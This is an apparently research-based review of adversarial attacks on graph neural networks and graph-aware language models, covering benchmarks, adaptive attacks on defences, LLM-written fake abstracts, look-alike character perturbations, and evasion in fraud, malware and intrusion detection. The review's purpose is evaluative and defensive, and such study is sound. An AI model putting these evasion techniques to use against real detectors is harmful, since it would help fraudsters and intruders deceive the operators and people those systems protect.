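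Another explanation is that the papers' words identify their subjects so clearly that a few odd citations shouldn't matter. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation for citation networks like Cora. The model that ignored links classified only 62% of Cora's papers correctly, against 87% for the best model that used them, so the links carry a good deal of information. In the product network, the gap was only 9 percentage points, so added links should change the correct answer less often there.

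Published attack success rates don't show how many of the successes were errors by the model. If a model changes its answer after an attacker adds one link, and the attacker then adds six more, the new answer may be correct for the final graph even though the model was fragile at the start. Recording how many edits it takes to change the model's answer would be more informative than recording its answer after the attacker has made every allowed edit.

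The reference classifier's answer can also be wrong. It gives the most probable label for the altered network, but each node received its true label before it had any links, so an attacker's links can't change it. A fraudster who buys something from four honest shops is still a fraudster, so his attack is valid for the bank's purposes even if the reference classifier would also take him for an honest customer.

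In such a case, the problem is the evidence rather than the model, so a better GNN trained on the same kind of data wouldn't help much. The reference classifier also assumes that all the links formed normally. A bank that allows for attackers could give less weight to four payments made within an hour, or check the customer's identity. Other labels are partly defined by the links. If the label records which community a user belongs to, someone who keeps two old friends and makes four new ones elsewhere may really have changed communities. In that case, a model that changes its answer has not made an error.

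## How well do graph attacks do when they are tested under realistic conditions?

Most published success rates for graph attacks come from tests designed by the attacks' inventors, who chose the targets, the settings of the model under attack and the number of changes allowed. Each of these choices can raise the success rate. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) ran seven attacks through one common test, using 453,461 training runs.

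More than three quarters of those runs were used to choose settings. An operator normally tries many combinations of settings, such as the number of rounds and the learning rate, and keeps the one that is most accurate on data held back from training. Ngo and colleagues did this for every model, including the attackers' surrogates, whereas earlier tests often used one fixed set of values.

The tests used three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed), two networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel) and a much larger citation network of 169,343 computer science papers. In each test, the attacks tried to mislead the model about 50 nodes that it had labelled correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten the model was most confident about, the ten it was least confident about, and ten chosen at random.

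The attacker could add or delete between one and five links. He knew the whole network, the nodes' features and the training labels, but not the target model. The test therefore models the operator more realistically than the attacker, who has far more information and freedom than most outsiders.

### What one change achieves

The table shows how many targets an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN) mislabelled after it was retrained on the altered graph. The naive attack is a simple program that Ngo and colleagues wrote for comparison.

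| Network | Strongest attack, one change | Strongest attack, five changes | Naive attack, one change | Naive attack, five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 33.5% | 65.1% | 15.5% | 34.7% |
| Citeseer | 36.4% | 63.7% | 16.3% | 42.9% |
| PubMed | 35.6% | 59.2% | 9.7% | 23.2% |

Without retraining, one change succeeded against 32% to 36% of targets, so retraining didn't protect the operator. Nettack's average success rate with one change across four undefended models was 27.8% when the attack came after training (evasion) and 32.5% when it came before training (poisoning).

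A third of the 50 targets is about 17. Of the 50, 20 were chosen because they had few links or the model was unsure about them, and another 20 because they should be hard to mislead. A different mix would give a different average, so the figure doesn't mean that one change would mislead the model about a third of all papers.

In the original tests of Nettack, a retrained GCN mislabelled 99% of targets on Cora-ML. In the new benchmark, a retrained GCN mislabelled 58% to 63% of targets when Nettack made five changes. Much of the difference probably arises because the original tests allowed more changes for targets with more links. Even five changes may alter the correct label of a paper with only a few links.

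### Well-connected targets cost more

The attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets, even when the models had no defence. The next table gives averages for three of the strongest attacks against the four undefended models.

| Target's links | Misled on Cora | Misled on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
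| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The fall in success rates as nodes gain links isn't perfectly steady, and results for nodes with ten or more links vary widely. But the trend is strong enough that the choice of targets affects the average. Ngo and colleagues found that choosing some targets by degree lowered the attacks' success rates by about 10 percentage points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed. They suggest that earlier studies overstated the danger by seldom testing well-connected nodes.

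Well-connected nodes can still be attacked, however. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) limited the attacker's changes to a percentage of each target's degree, or number of links, and found that degree then made no difference. An attacker allowed five changes against nodes with five links succeeded as often as one allowed a single change against nodes with one link. This fits the simple averaging model, where better-connected accounts need more new links to flip. If each link is about equally hard to add, well-connected accounts are harder to attack than new or little-used ones. Ngo and colleagues therefore suggest that operators concentrate their defences on nodes with few links.

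Degree also doesn't fully explain how vulnerable a node is. Pages in the Squirrel network have more than 40 links on average, yet the strongest attack misled a GCN on 70% of targets with a single change. Most links there join pages with different labels, so many of the GCN's correct predictions may have rested on weak evidence. Nettack, one of the best attacks on the citation networks, misled the GCN on only 2% of the same targets. An attacker who chooses a method because it works well on citation networks could therefore fail on almost every target in another kind of network.

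Changes to features show the same pattern as changes to links. In the benchmark, they misled the models about 95% of the nodes with few links and 12% of those with many. But well-connected nodes can be useful for misleading a model about others. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, calculated how an attacker who can alter every node's features should divide a limited total change among them. For a simplified GCN without the non-linear function, the largest overall effect comes from

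size of the change to node i ∝ √(dᵢ + 1)

where dᵢ is the node's degree. A node with 15 links should get a change twice as large as one with three, since √(16/4) = 2. The direction of the change is the same for every node and depends only on the model's weights.

Mafi and colleagues report that an attack based on this formula was up to 70 times as fast as Nettack. On networks whose features can take any value, it was about as effective against four other kinds of GNN as against the model it was prepared on. This doesn't contradict Ngo and colleagues, because the formula is used to choose where to place changes, not to find nodes that the model is easily misled about.

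### Does a larger network protect its nodes?

Only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit on the network of 169,343 papers, and one of those was the naive attack. Ngo and colleagues conclude that most attacks scale too poorly for practical use, since even this network is small by industry standards. The next table shows how long each attack took to choose one change for one target, excluding the seconds needed to train a surrogate.

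| Attack | How it chooses a change | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Naive attack | Picks from a random sample by degree and features | 0.1 seconds |
| SGA | Searches only a small area around the target | 0.5 seconds |
| PR-BCD | Searches random samples of all possible links | 13 seconds |
| GOttack | Searches only nodes in certain positions in the network | 10 minutes |
| Nettack | Scores all permitted changes | 21 minutes |
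| FGA, PGD | Calculate a gradient for every pair of nodes | Ran out of memory |

(This FGA is unrelated to the word-swapping attack of the same name.)

Memory is a barrier to these attacks. A table with a cell for every pair of nodes has about 28.7 billion cells and takes up more than 100 gigabytes, while each graphics card in the study had 44 gigabytes. The time limit matters less for an attacker with one target, because Nettack needs only 21 minutes per target. It would need over 17 hours for 50 targets, and the benchmark repeats the attack several times with five different budgets.

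The fastest of the serious attacks was also the most successful on this network. The next table compares SGA's results against an undefended GCN that the operator hasn't retrained.

| Network | Nodes | Misled by one change | Misled by five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 26.3% | 60.7% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 23.5% | 53.7% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 34.3% | 54.8% |
| Large citation network | 169,343 | 36.7% | 58.7% |

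With five changes, SGA caused GraphSAGE, the other model tested on the large network, to misclassify about 71% of targets. The large network gave no visible protection, even though its papers average about 14 links each, compared with fewer than five in the smaller citation networks. This makes sense for a GNN with few rounds, because the label it predicts for a node depends only on the node's surroundings, however large the rest of the network is. The labels are also harder to predict, with 40 subjects instead of three to seven, so the model's correct predictions may have had lower confidence.

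This evidence is more limited than the rest because Ngo and colleagues split the large network into training and test data in only one way and tested no defended model on it.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler et al., 2021) introduced PR-BCD, which avoids the memory problem by considering one random block of possible links at a time. The method calculates gradients for that block, keeps the most promising links, replaces the others with a new random selection and repeats. Its memory use depends on the size of the block rather than the size of the network. With a block of one million links, it examines about one in 14,000 of the possible links in the large citation network at each step.

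### Tuning can help either side

Tuning a model's settings, as an operator would, changed the attacks' success rates by about 5 percentage points on average and by up to 19. In poisoning attacks, SGA's success rate against GIN, another common GNN, changed by an average of 15 points. Tuning generally made models more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but on PubMed it sometimes made them more resistant, especially GraphSAGE. Studies that used untuned models may therefore have overstated or understated the danger.

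These tests selected the settings that were most accurate on unaltered data. Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that kept this accuracy and also withstood attacks. They found substantial gains for most of the models they tested, including the undefended GCN, and also found that more accurate models tended to be more robust. An operator may therefore gain some protection without installing a defence, if they include attacks when testing settings.

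### What defences achieve against an attacker who doesn't know about them

The most successful defence on the citation networks was GNNGuard. Before every round, it compares the current lists of numbers of each pair of linked nodes and gives their link the weight

weight = cosine similarity, if this is at least 0.1; otherwise 0

so that very dissimilar neighbours no longer influence each other. It then rescales the weights and carries some of them over from one round to the next, so that they don't change abruptly. With one changed link, the attacks misled GNNGuard about 5.0% of targets on average in evasion and 5.9% in poisoning.

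Most of the other defences did much worse. The next table gives averages over all seven attacks, both evasion and poisoning, and the three smaller citation networks. RUNG and GCORN took too long on PubMed, so their figures cover only the other two networks.

| Model | Misled by one change | Misled by five changes |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 5% | 18% |
| RUNG | 19% | 33% |
| GARNET | 19% | 45% |
| GRAND | 20% | 41% |
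| GCORN | 21% | 35% |
| ElasticGNN | 23% | 44% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 25% | 51% |
| RobustGCN | 29% | 56% |
| Undefended GCN | 29% | 56% (poisoning only) |

RobustGCN was therefore no better on average than no defence, and Jaccard-GCN was only slightly better. Jaccard-GCN also removes links between dissimilar nodes, but it does so once, before training, using the nodes' original features.

The naive attack did surprisingly well against defended models. It chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to add or delete a link. To add one, it links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours at random and disconnects the one that, together with its own neighbours, has the largest feature values. It uses no surrogate or gradients, and on Cora it prepared 50 one-change attacks in 0.2 seconds, while Nettack took 20 seconds.

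This program had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion comparisons and 18 of 45 poisoning comparisons. Ngo and colleagues suspect that defences are built to handle the changes that optimised attacks make, and handle cruder changes less well. The result casts doubt on how much more effective the elaborate attacks are once the operator has a defence.

But the naive attack sometimes came first while doing little damage. Against GNNGuard on PubMed, it came first in evasion by misleading the model about 6.5% of targets with one change, compared with 4.3% for the runner-up. Many of its other wins were probably against GRAND, which trains on copies of the network with randomly erased features. It won 26 of 30 comparisons against GRAND but came last in every comparison against Jaccard-GCN.

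GNNGuard's low figures should also be read with care, because the benchmark attacks only nodes that the model labels correctly beforehand, so the results don't show any accuracy a defence loses on unaltered data. On Chameleon, no attack misled GNNGuard on any target, regardless of the number of changes, because GNNGuard deleted every link in the network and left the attackers nothing to influence. Linked pages in Chameleon are usually dissimilar, so none of the links passed GNNGuard's similarity test. The model then judged each page only by its own words, which doesn't require a GNN. On Squirrel, the other Wikipedia network, the attacks misled GNNGuard on 31% of targets with one change.

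RUNG reduces the influence of neighbours that differ sharply from a node, and it did better on the Wikipedia networks. With one change, no evasion attack succeeded against more than 3% of targets. But after retraining on the altered network, the strongest attacks succeeded against 21% of targets on Squirrel and 16% on Chameleon. Testing RUNG only in evasion would therefore greatly overstate its robustness.

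### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed to defeat a particular defence because they wanted to study attackers and operators who don't know each other's methods. Their figures for defended models are therefore not a worst case.

Mujkanovic and colleagues studied the worst case. They sorted 49 published defences by how they work and, before running any tests, chose seven, nearly all from different categories. The seven included GNNGuard, GRAND, RobustGCN and Jaccard-GCN. The researchers designed a white-box adaptive attack for each defence and compared it with the usual test, which uses attacks prepared on an undefended GCN. They ran the tests on two small citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer.

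To compare defences across budgets, they measured how far a model's accuracy stays above that of a model that ignores links:

robustness = ∫ (accuracy with b changes − accuracy without links) db

The sum runs from b = 0 to the point where the two accuracies meet, because beyond that point the operator would do better by discarding the network. They scaled the result so that 0 means no better than ignoring links and 1 means perfect accuracy. They used a similar measure for attacks on single nodes.

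The adaptive attacks reduced robustness by 40% on average, so a defence that seemed to score 0.50 would typically score about 0.30. Under these attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. GRAND kept some advantage in some settings, as did a defence that replaces the average over a node's neighbours with a kind of median, but GNNGuard did not.

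Many defences fail because they filter links by a property chosen to separate an attacker's links from genuine ones, often based on the output of a single older attack. An attacker who knows the filter can choose only links that pass it. For Jaccard-GCN, this meant ignoring links between nodes with dissimilar features, and Mujkanovic and colleagues developed a first working attack in about half an hour. Against GNNGuard, the strongest attacks joined nodes with very similar features and deleted more links than usual.

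The adaptive attack on SVD-GCN took about three days. SVD-GCN keeps only the broad patterns in the table of links and discards the fine detail, where earlier attacks had made most of their changes. The adaptive attack calculates which changes would survive this simplification, mostly those to links between well-connected nodes. Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML reduced the model's accuracy to below 24%, which is far worse than with no defence.

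It is uncertain how much of this an outsider could achieve. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model. An attack built for one defence was nearly always the strongest against that defence, and no single set of changes defeated them all. But attacks built for one defence often worked well against others, especially those built for ProGNN, which learns a corrected version of the network during training. Several popular defences filter out dissimilar neighbours, so an attacker who doesn't know which defence the operator uses can still guess that it is safer to use only similar ones. Jo and colleagues found that avoiding conspicuous links like this weakened an attack on an undefended model by at most 2 percentage points.

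Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on some defended models as well as on a surrogate, and report only marginal differences. This is weak evidence that the defences would withstand a tailored attack, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that applying an existing attack directly to a defended model can fail for technical reasons. For example, GNNGuard's filter can keep the effect of a rejected link out of the gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore moved the filter to a different point in the calculation while preparing their attack, then tested the result against the complete defence.

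They also tried an adaptive attack on the large citation network, using PR-BCD against a defence that removes links between dissimilar papers. The defence gave some protection against an attack prepared on an undefended GCN, but did slightly worse than no defence against the adaptive attack. They ran this test only once, so the small difference between the defended and undefended models may be due to chance, but the result suggests that the problem isn't confined to small networks.

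*GPromptShield* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and recommends that defences stop relying on hand-picked properties. It describes training a detector to recognise and remove adversarial links that a program generates. Such a detector might pick up differences that no designer would think of. But it learns from the links its makers generate, so an attacker who generates links differently, or tests them against a copy of the detector, may still get past it.

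## Can a computed change to a graph be carried out in a real system?

A GNN receives a list of numbers that other software has calculated from a paper, a payment or a program. Most attack programs change that list directly, but a real attacker has to upload a paper, make a payment or release a program, and hope that the software turns it into the intended numbers.

If φ is the software that turns an object into its features, and x′ is the list of features an attack program has chosen, the attacker needs an object z′ for which

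φ(z′) = x′

Sometimes no such object exists. Suppose a bank describes each account by its number of payments, their total and their average. An attack program that changes these numbers separately might produce 4 payments, a total of €100 and an average of €50, which is impossible because the average would have to be €25. In other cases the object exists but no longer does what the attacker needs, such as malware that crashes. The attacker may also not know φ, because the operator chooses it and has no reason to publish it.

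### Turning harmful numbers into an abstract

In a citation network, each node is a paper with a title and an abstract. Attacks that add fake nodes usually give each one only a list of numbers. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examined attacks in which the attacker has to supply text instead.

Their attacker adds fake papers to the network after the operator has trained the model. He knows the network and the training labels, but not the model. On Cora, he can add 60 papers with up to 20 links each. Twenty references are normal for one paper, but together the fake papers can add 1,200 links, about 23% of the number already in the network.

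The operator uses GTR, a language model that turns each text into a long list of numbers. In the first method, the attacker calculates the most harmful list for each fake paper, then uses an inversion program to guess a text that would produce it. This program recovers the text 66% of the time on ordinary passages averaging 16 tokens, but it failed almost completely on the harmful lists. When GTR processed the guessed texts, the cosine similarity between the resulting lists and the intended ones was only 0.06 to 0.14.

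The inversion fails because only a small part of the range of possible lists corresponds to sensible text, and the attack program isn't constrained to stay within it. The researchers then added the disguise that makes fake nodes resemble their neighbours, which keeps the lists closer to those of genuine papers. This raised the similarity to between 0.56 and 0.67, but the texts were still gibberish, with an average perplexity on Cora of 547, compared with 110 for the genuine papers.

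The second method starts from readable text. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write abstracts meant to confuse a GNN, for instance by being unlike the papers they link to, belonging to an unrelated field such as sport, or mixing all the subjects in the network. A program then chose the links. The table shows the share of papers that a graph convolutional network labelled correctly.

| Network | No attack | Harmful numbers, no text | Numbers turned into text | Text written by GPT-3.5 |
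|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2% | 31.1% | 65.8% | 80.8% |
| Citeseer | 75.9% | 21.5% | 65.1% | 73.3% |
| PubMed | 87.9% | 38.3% | 58.6% | 77.5% |

The last two columns use the same program to choose links, while the attack without text is the strongest of several. Turning the numbers into text preserved 20% to 59% of the damage, and the readable abstracts did only 5% to 21% as much damage as the numbers. Published results for fake nodes without text can therefore greatly exaggerate what an attacker could do to a network of documents.

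The readable abstracts may also be too predictable. On Cora their perplexity was between 14 and 21, far below the 110 of the genuine papers, so an operator could look for text with unusually low perplexity. However, these figures cover only the first 32 tokens of each text.

### Choosing words instead of numbers

The third method was the most successful, because it uses features that an attacker can reproduce. Some operators describe a paper by marking each word on a list of common words with a 1 if the paper contains it and a 0 if it doesn't. Any text that contains the words marked 1 and none of the words marked 0 has exactly the right features. Lei and colleagues used a list of 500 words, and their program works in four steps.

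1. It uses a surrogate model to calculate which words would make each fake paper most harmful, up to a fixed number. The average paper in Cora contains about 6% of the listed words, or 30.
2. It asks a language model for a title and abstract that contain those words and stay within a length limit, which is about 300 words for Cora.
3. If the language model is an open one, the program stops it from using any other word on the list by making those words almost impossible to choose.
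4. It checks which of the requested words are missing and asks for a correction, for up to three rounds. It keeps the version that contains the most.

On Cora, this reduced the GNN's accuracy from 86.5% to about 48%. The published examples are grammatical, but a specialist would probably find their combinations of technical terms odd.

The attacker could try to do more damage by requesting more words, but the language models then left out a larger share of them. When the program requested about 50 words for a Cora paper, GPT-3.5 used 81% of them and Llama 3 used 87%. When it requested 100, they used 53% and 51%. Doubling the request therefore added only about ten harmful words to each text. The attack on Cora and Citeseer was strongest at about 50 words and then weakened, while the same attack without text kept getting stronger.

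Similarity filters do little to limit this attacker. Suppose the target paper contains k words from the list, the fake paper contains m, and a filter like GNNGuard ignores any link between papers whose cosine similarity is below c. Lei and colleagues prove that the number of foreign words, meaning listed words that the target doesn't contain, can be as high as

m − c√(mk)

rounded down. If both papers contain 30 listed words and c is 0.1, the limit is 30 − 0.1 × 30 = 27. The fake paper then needs to share only three words with its target. Raising c to 0.5 lowers the limit to 15, but such a strict filter would also cut many genuine links.

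A filter can still make the attack harder in practice, because the attacker needs more words to do the same damage. To reduce accuracy by 10% on Cora or Citeseer despite the filter, the attacker would have to give each fake paper about as many listed words as the genuine paper that has the most, or more.

The attack also depends on knowing how the operator turns text into numbers. The next table shows accuracy on Cora when the attacker guesses this method correctly and incorrectly.

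| Operator uses | No attack | Text prepared for the word list | Text prepared for GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 86.5% | 48.3% | 84.9% |
| GTR | 87.2% | 78.2% | 66.7% |

An attack loses most of its effect if the attacker wrongly guesses how the operator converts text into numbers. Gibberish prepared for GTR is almost harmless to a model that uses the word list, because it contains few of the listed words. On the citation network of 169,343 papers, 1,500 fake papers prepared for the word list reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 54.0% when the operator used the word list, and from 72.4% to 65.1% when the operator used GTR. On a social network of Reddit users, attacks based on a wrong guess changed accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

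An operator can also give the texts to a language model instead of using a GNN. In one test, a language model labelled 89.8% of PubMed's papers correctly from their own text alone, so fake neighbours could not affect the result. On Cora, it needed the neighbours' texts to reach 78.6%, and the attack lowered this to 74.8%. An operator who suspects an attack can always ignore the neighbours, which would have given 67.9% on Cora.

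### An attacker who asks the model

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) studies an attacker who needs no surrogate model and doesn't have to guess how the operator encodes text. The attacker queries the target model, receives its probabilities, and adds fake nodes before the operator retrains. The target models use a language model to turn each node's text into numbers and a GNN to combine them.

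The program, also called GRAPHTEXTACK, imitates evolution. For each fake node it starts with 30 random candidates, each with a set of links and a label. It ranks them by

α × (average change in the model's confidence near the fake node) + β × (PageRank of the fake node)

where PageRank is a measure of how central a node is in the network, and α and β set the balance between the two. It keeps the best candidates, combines their links, makes some random changes and ranks the results again, for up to 50 rounds. Each fake node gets as many links as a typical genuine node.

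The table gives the share of nodes the model labelled correctly after retraining. The simple attack links each fake node to existing nodes at random, favouring those with many links.

| Network | No attack | GRAPHTEXTACK, 1% fake nodes | GRAPHTEXTACK, 5% fake nodes | Simple attack, 5% fake nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.0% | 62.0% | 72.4% |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia pages) | 76.3% | 71.7% | 61.4% | 70.0% |
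| Large citation network | 75.4% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Products bought together | 83.5% | 79.0% | 69.1% | 75.3% |

On PubMed, adding 5% fake nodes lowered accuracy to 42%, but the paper gives both 71.7% and 76.2% as the accuracy before the attack.

In these four networks, the simple attack did between 43% and 70% as much damage as GRAPHTEXTACK, without any queries. Against a second model, the share varied more, from 12% on Cora to 83% on the product network. Other programs that do use surrogates came within about one percentage point of GRAPHTEXTACK at the 5% level in the table, so GRAPHTEXTACK's main advantage is that it requires less information.

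GRAPHTEXTACK gives each fake node features drawn from those of existing nodes with the chosen label, which avoids having to write a text. An attacker could probably get such features by copying an existing paper's abstract or an existing product's description. The copy would read naturally, but a check for duplicates could catch it. Paraphrasing the text would get past a simple check and should change the features only slightly, though the study didn't test this.

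Querying the model is a more serious obstacle. To rank a candidate, the program needs the model's output for a network that contains it. In a study this takes a fraction of a second, because the researchers can add a node to their copy and remove it again. On a live platform, the attacker would have to open an account, connect it, wait for the model to process it and check how the scores of neighboring accounts had changed. With 30 candidates and 50 rounds, he might have to do this up to 1,500 times for each fake node. Adding 5% fake nodes to Cora means adding 135, which could take up to about 200,000 trials. He would also need to see the model's probabilities for other people's accounts, which few platforms show to outsiders.

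An attacker with access to a model that accepts any graph as input could run the search on his own copy of the network. Calculating PageRank also requires every link in the network, and these links are public for citations and Wikipedia but not for bank payments.

### Models that read both the text and the links

Operators have started to use language models for work that GNNs used to do. One approach is to train a language model to label a node from the text of the node and its neighbours. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, compared such models with GNNs on ten networks of papers, web pages, social media users and products.

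In most of their tests, the attacker knew the data but not the model. They deliberately gave the attacker more power than a real one would have, to reveal differences between the models. The attacker could alter links amounting to 20% of the network's total after training or 30% before it, or replace the texts of 40% of the nodes to be labelled or 80% of the training nodes. These tests help an operator choose a model but don't measure how much damage an outsider could do.

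No existing model performed well against both changed links and replaced texts. A language model trained on the texts of nodes and their neighbours withstood changed links better than most GNNs built to resist attacks, at least when the changes came after training. It did much worse when the attacker replaced texts. On Citeseer, replacing 80% of the training texts lowered its accuracy by 25%, compared with 5% to 10% for most GNNs. A GNN can make up for a bad text by averaging over the neighbours, while a language model relies more on the text itself.

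The choice of text encoder also mattered. GNNGuard was among the best defences against links changed after training when it received features from a modern language model instead of a word list. But it was vulnerable when texts were replaced, because its filter compares texts and makes mistakes when they are false.

The researchers propose training one language model both to recognise a text that doesn't belong to its node and to then label that node from its neighbours alone. If a node's text is dissimilar to those of more than half its neighbours, the system treats the links as tampered with and removes the dissimilar neighbours. The combined method gave the most balanced protection. However, the rule for removing neighbours is another similarity filter, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attackers who know about such filters can choose links that pass them.

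*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on two systems that convert a graph's links into a form a language model can process alongside text. LLaGA does this by arranging each node's neighbours in a fixed pattern, and GraphPrompter does it with a GNN. The language models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The attacker knew nothing about the systems but had full access to the data they processed and could change 10% of the links.

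He could also alter the texts with the look-alike or reordering characters that Boucher and colleagues studied. The changes came to at most 10% of the average text's length. The researchers searched for changes that spoiled an English-to-French translation, assuming that text which confuses a translation program will also confuse other language models. The table shows accuracy when the attack came after training.

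| System and network | No attack | Changed links | Look-alike characters | Reordered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Citeseer | 71% | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 90% | 73% | 36% | 28% |
| GraphPrompter, Citeseer | 70% | 56% | 52% | 27% |
| GraphPrompter, PubMed | 90% | 77% | 55% | 42% |

Altered characters did more damage than changed links in every row and are much easier to carry out. The attacker already has the finished text, so they don't have to reconstruct it from a list of numbers, and a reader sees nothing odd. But the budget limited the changes to each text but not the number of texts altered, while a real attacker can usually alter only what they have written. The results don't show how much harm a few altered texts would do to the nodes around them.

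The same changes do less damage when made before training. Look-alike characters introduced at that stage reduced GraphPrompter's accuracy by only 7% to 13% of its original value. In Ma, Trivedi and Koutra's tests, the strongest of three attacks that altered texts throughout the network before training lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 8 percentage points.

LLaGA's fixed pattern creates another weakness. If the pattern has room for ten neighbours and a node has only three, LLaGA fills the other seven places with blanks. An attacker who links the node to unrelated, well-connected nodes can fill the blanks with misleading information. This reduced LLaGA's accuracy from 89% to 30% on Cora and from 71% to 24% on Citeseer, but only from 90% to 76% on PubMed. New accounts have the most blanks, so they would be the easiest targets. The attacker still has to control one end of each link, as in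 earlier attacks.

As a defence, Olatunji and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo look for and repair suspicious passages, then removed links between dissimilar nodes. On Cora, a basic version of this defence raised LLaGA's accuracy under attack from 44% to 62%. The attack in that test changed links, so the result is little evidence of how well GPT-4 Turbo repairs disguised text. An operator can remove many of the reordering characters without a language model by normalising the text, as Boucher and colleagues recommend.

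### Payments, programs and network traffic

A fake abstract only has to be readable, but payments, programs and network connections also have to work, and changing one thing often changes others.

In the simple averaging model, a fraudster whose account has made 20 payments averaging €500 to other fraudsters would need 22 payments to honest accounts to look honest. At €5 each, these would cost him only €110. But they would also change the account's features, raising its number of payments from 20 to 42 and lowering their average from €500 to about €241. An attack program that adds links while keeping the features fixed would not account for this change. The new features might make the account look more honest, or they might match the pattern of someone testing stolen cards with small purchases.

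A gang can divide the work among its members, who control both ends of the links among themselves and can spread the payments over many accounts and several weeks. However, they still have to get the stolen money out, so they have to keep some of the links that identify them.

For malware, the graph usually describes the program itself. Each node might be a function (a small block of instructions), and each link a call from one function to another. The attacker wrote the program and controls the whole graph, so he has more freedom than almost any other attacker. Adding is easier than deleting here too, because the program can contain functions that never run, but removing a call it depends on will break it. Sometimes he can route a call through an intermediate function, which removes one link and adds two. He then has to run the altered program to check that it still works. A researcher who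 only changes the table of links can't know whether any working program matches the result.

Network intrusion detection looks for hostile traffic between computers. In a graph where the nodes are computers and the links are connections, an intruder who controls one computer can add connections to any machine he can reach. He can't erase the connections he needs, and he has little control over how the other machines reply. The number of connections and the size of each one also limit each other. To steal 2 gigabytes of data, he can send it in one connection or in a thousand connections of 2 megabytes, but the total can't fall much unless he compresses the data or takes less. Sending it slowly makes each hour look more normal but gives the defenders more time to find him.

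A success rate for any of these applications therefore needs to be accompanied by the share of altered payments, programs or connections that still worked. If 90% of altered programs fool the model but only 40% of all altered programs still run, then between 30% and 40% do both. The share is 40% if every program that runs fools the model, and 30% if the 10% that don't fool it all run.

### False facts in a knowledge graph

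A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for example between a company and the city where it is headquartered. Software can build one by extracting facts from web pages, and a question-answering system follows the links to find an answer. An attacker can try to add a link by publishing a web page, without access to the database.

Five steps have to succeed. The software has to collect the page, extract the false statement as the attacker intended, and attach it to the right company rather than another of the same name. The statement then has to survive any comparison with other sources, and the system has to use it when someone asks the question. If each step had an independent 70% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 17% of the time.

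The attacker can improve these odds by making the statement as easy as possible for the software to parse, which is the opposite of disguising a text. The attack is most likely to fail when the software compares the statement with other sources. A false headquarters for a famous company would contradict thousands of pages, while a false fact about an obscure company might contradict none.

### Link farms and fake accounts

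People altered graphs for profit long before researchers attacked GNNs. Search engines have used the links between web pages to rank them, so some site owners built link farms, groups of pages made mainly to link to a page the owners wanted to promote.

PageRank, the measure that Google originally used, shows why this can pay. It imagines someone who follows a random link from the current page with probability β, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's rank is the share of time this person spends on it. Suppose a farm has M pages on a web of N pages. Each of them links only to the promoted page, which links back to all of them. If genuine links from elsewhere contribute x to the promoted page's rank y, then

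y ≈ x + β² y + β(1 − β) M/N

The second term is the rank that the page sends to the farm and gets back, and the third comes from people who jump to a farm page at random. Solving for y gives

y ≈ x / (1 − β²) + (β / (1 + β)) × M/N

With β at 0.85, the farm multiplies the value of the genuine links by 3.6. Each farm page also adds 0.46 times the rank of an average page, so 1,000 farm pages add the rank of 460 average pages. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra, and the site owner can build the farm exactly as calculated because he owns every page in it. But a simple farm's regular structure makes it easy to recognise, and search engines can ignore links from pages that no outside page links to.

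Fake accounts work in a similar way on social networks. Their owners fill in profiles, have the accounts follow one another and try to get real people to accept them. They can then sell followers or make an opinion look popular. Linking to genuine accounts or pages can make fake ones look genuine, and it can also harm the genuine ones. Olatunji and colleagues give the example of hoax articles on Wikipedia, which could be linked to real articles so that a model puts the real ones in the wrong category.

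Owners of link farms and fake accounts start with pages and profiles they can make and see which ones work. Every change they try can therefore be carried out, and they don't have to solve φ(z′) = x′. They may never find the most damaging change, but the simple attack in Ma, Trivedi and Koutra's comparison suggests that linking to popular nodes can sometimes achieve a good part of its effect.

Link farms and fake accounts are evidence that people will manipulate a graph when they benefit from it, but not that anyone has used an optimised attack on a GNN to do it. The four studies of networks containing text don't document such a case either, because they tested attacks only on research copies built from public data.

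## Do real attackers use these methods, and when would they pay?

Running a link farm or hiding instructions in a manuscript requires no mathematics, but most attacks in research papers rely on the model's gradient. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or gradient calculations.

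They then examined data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

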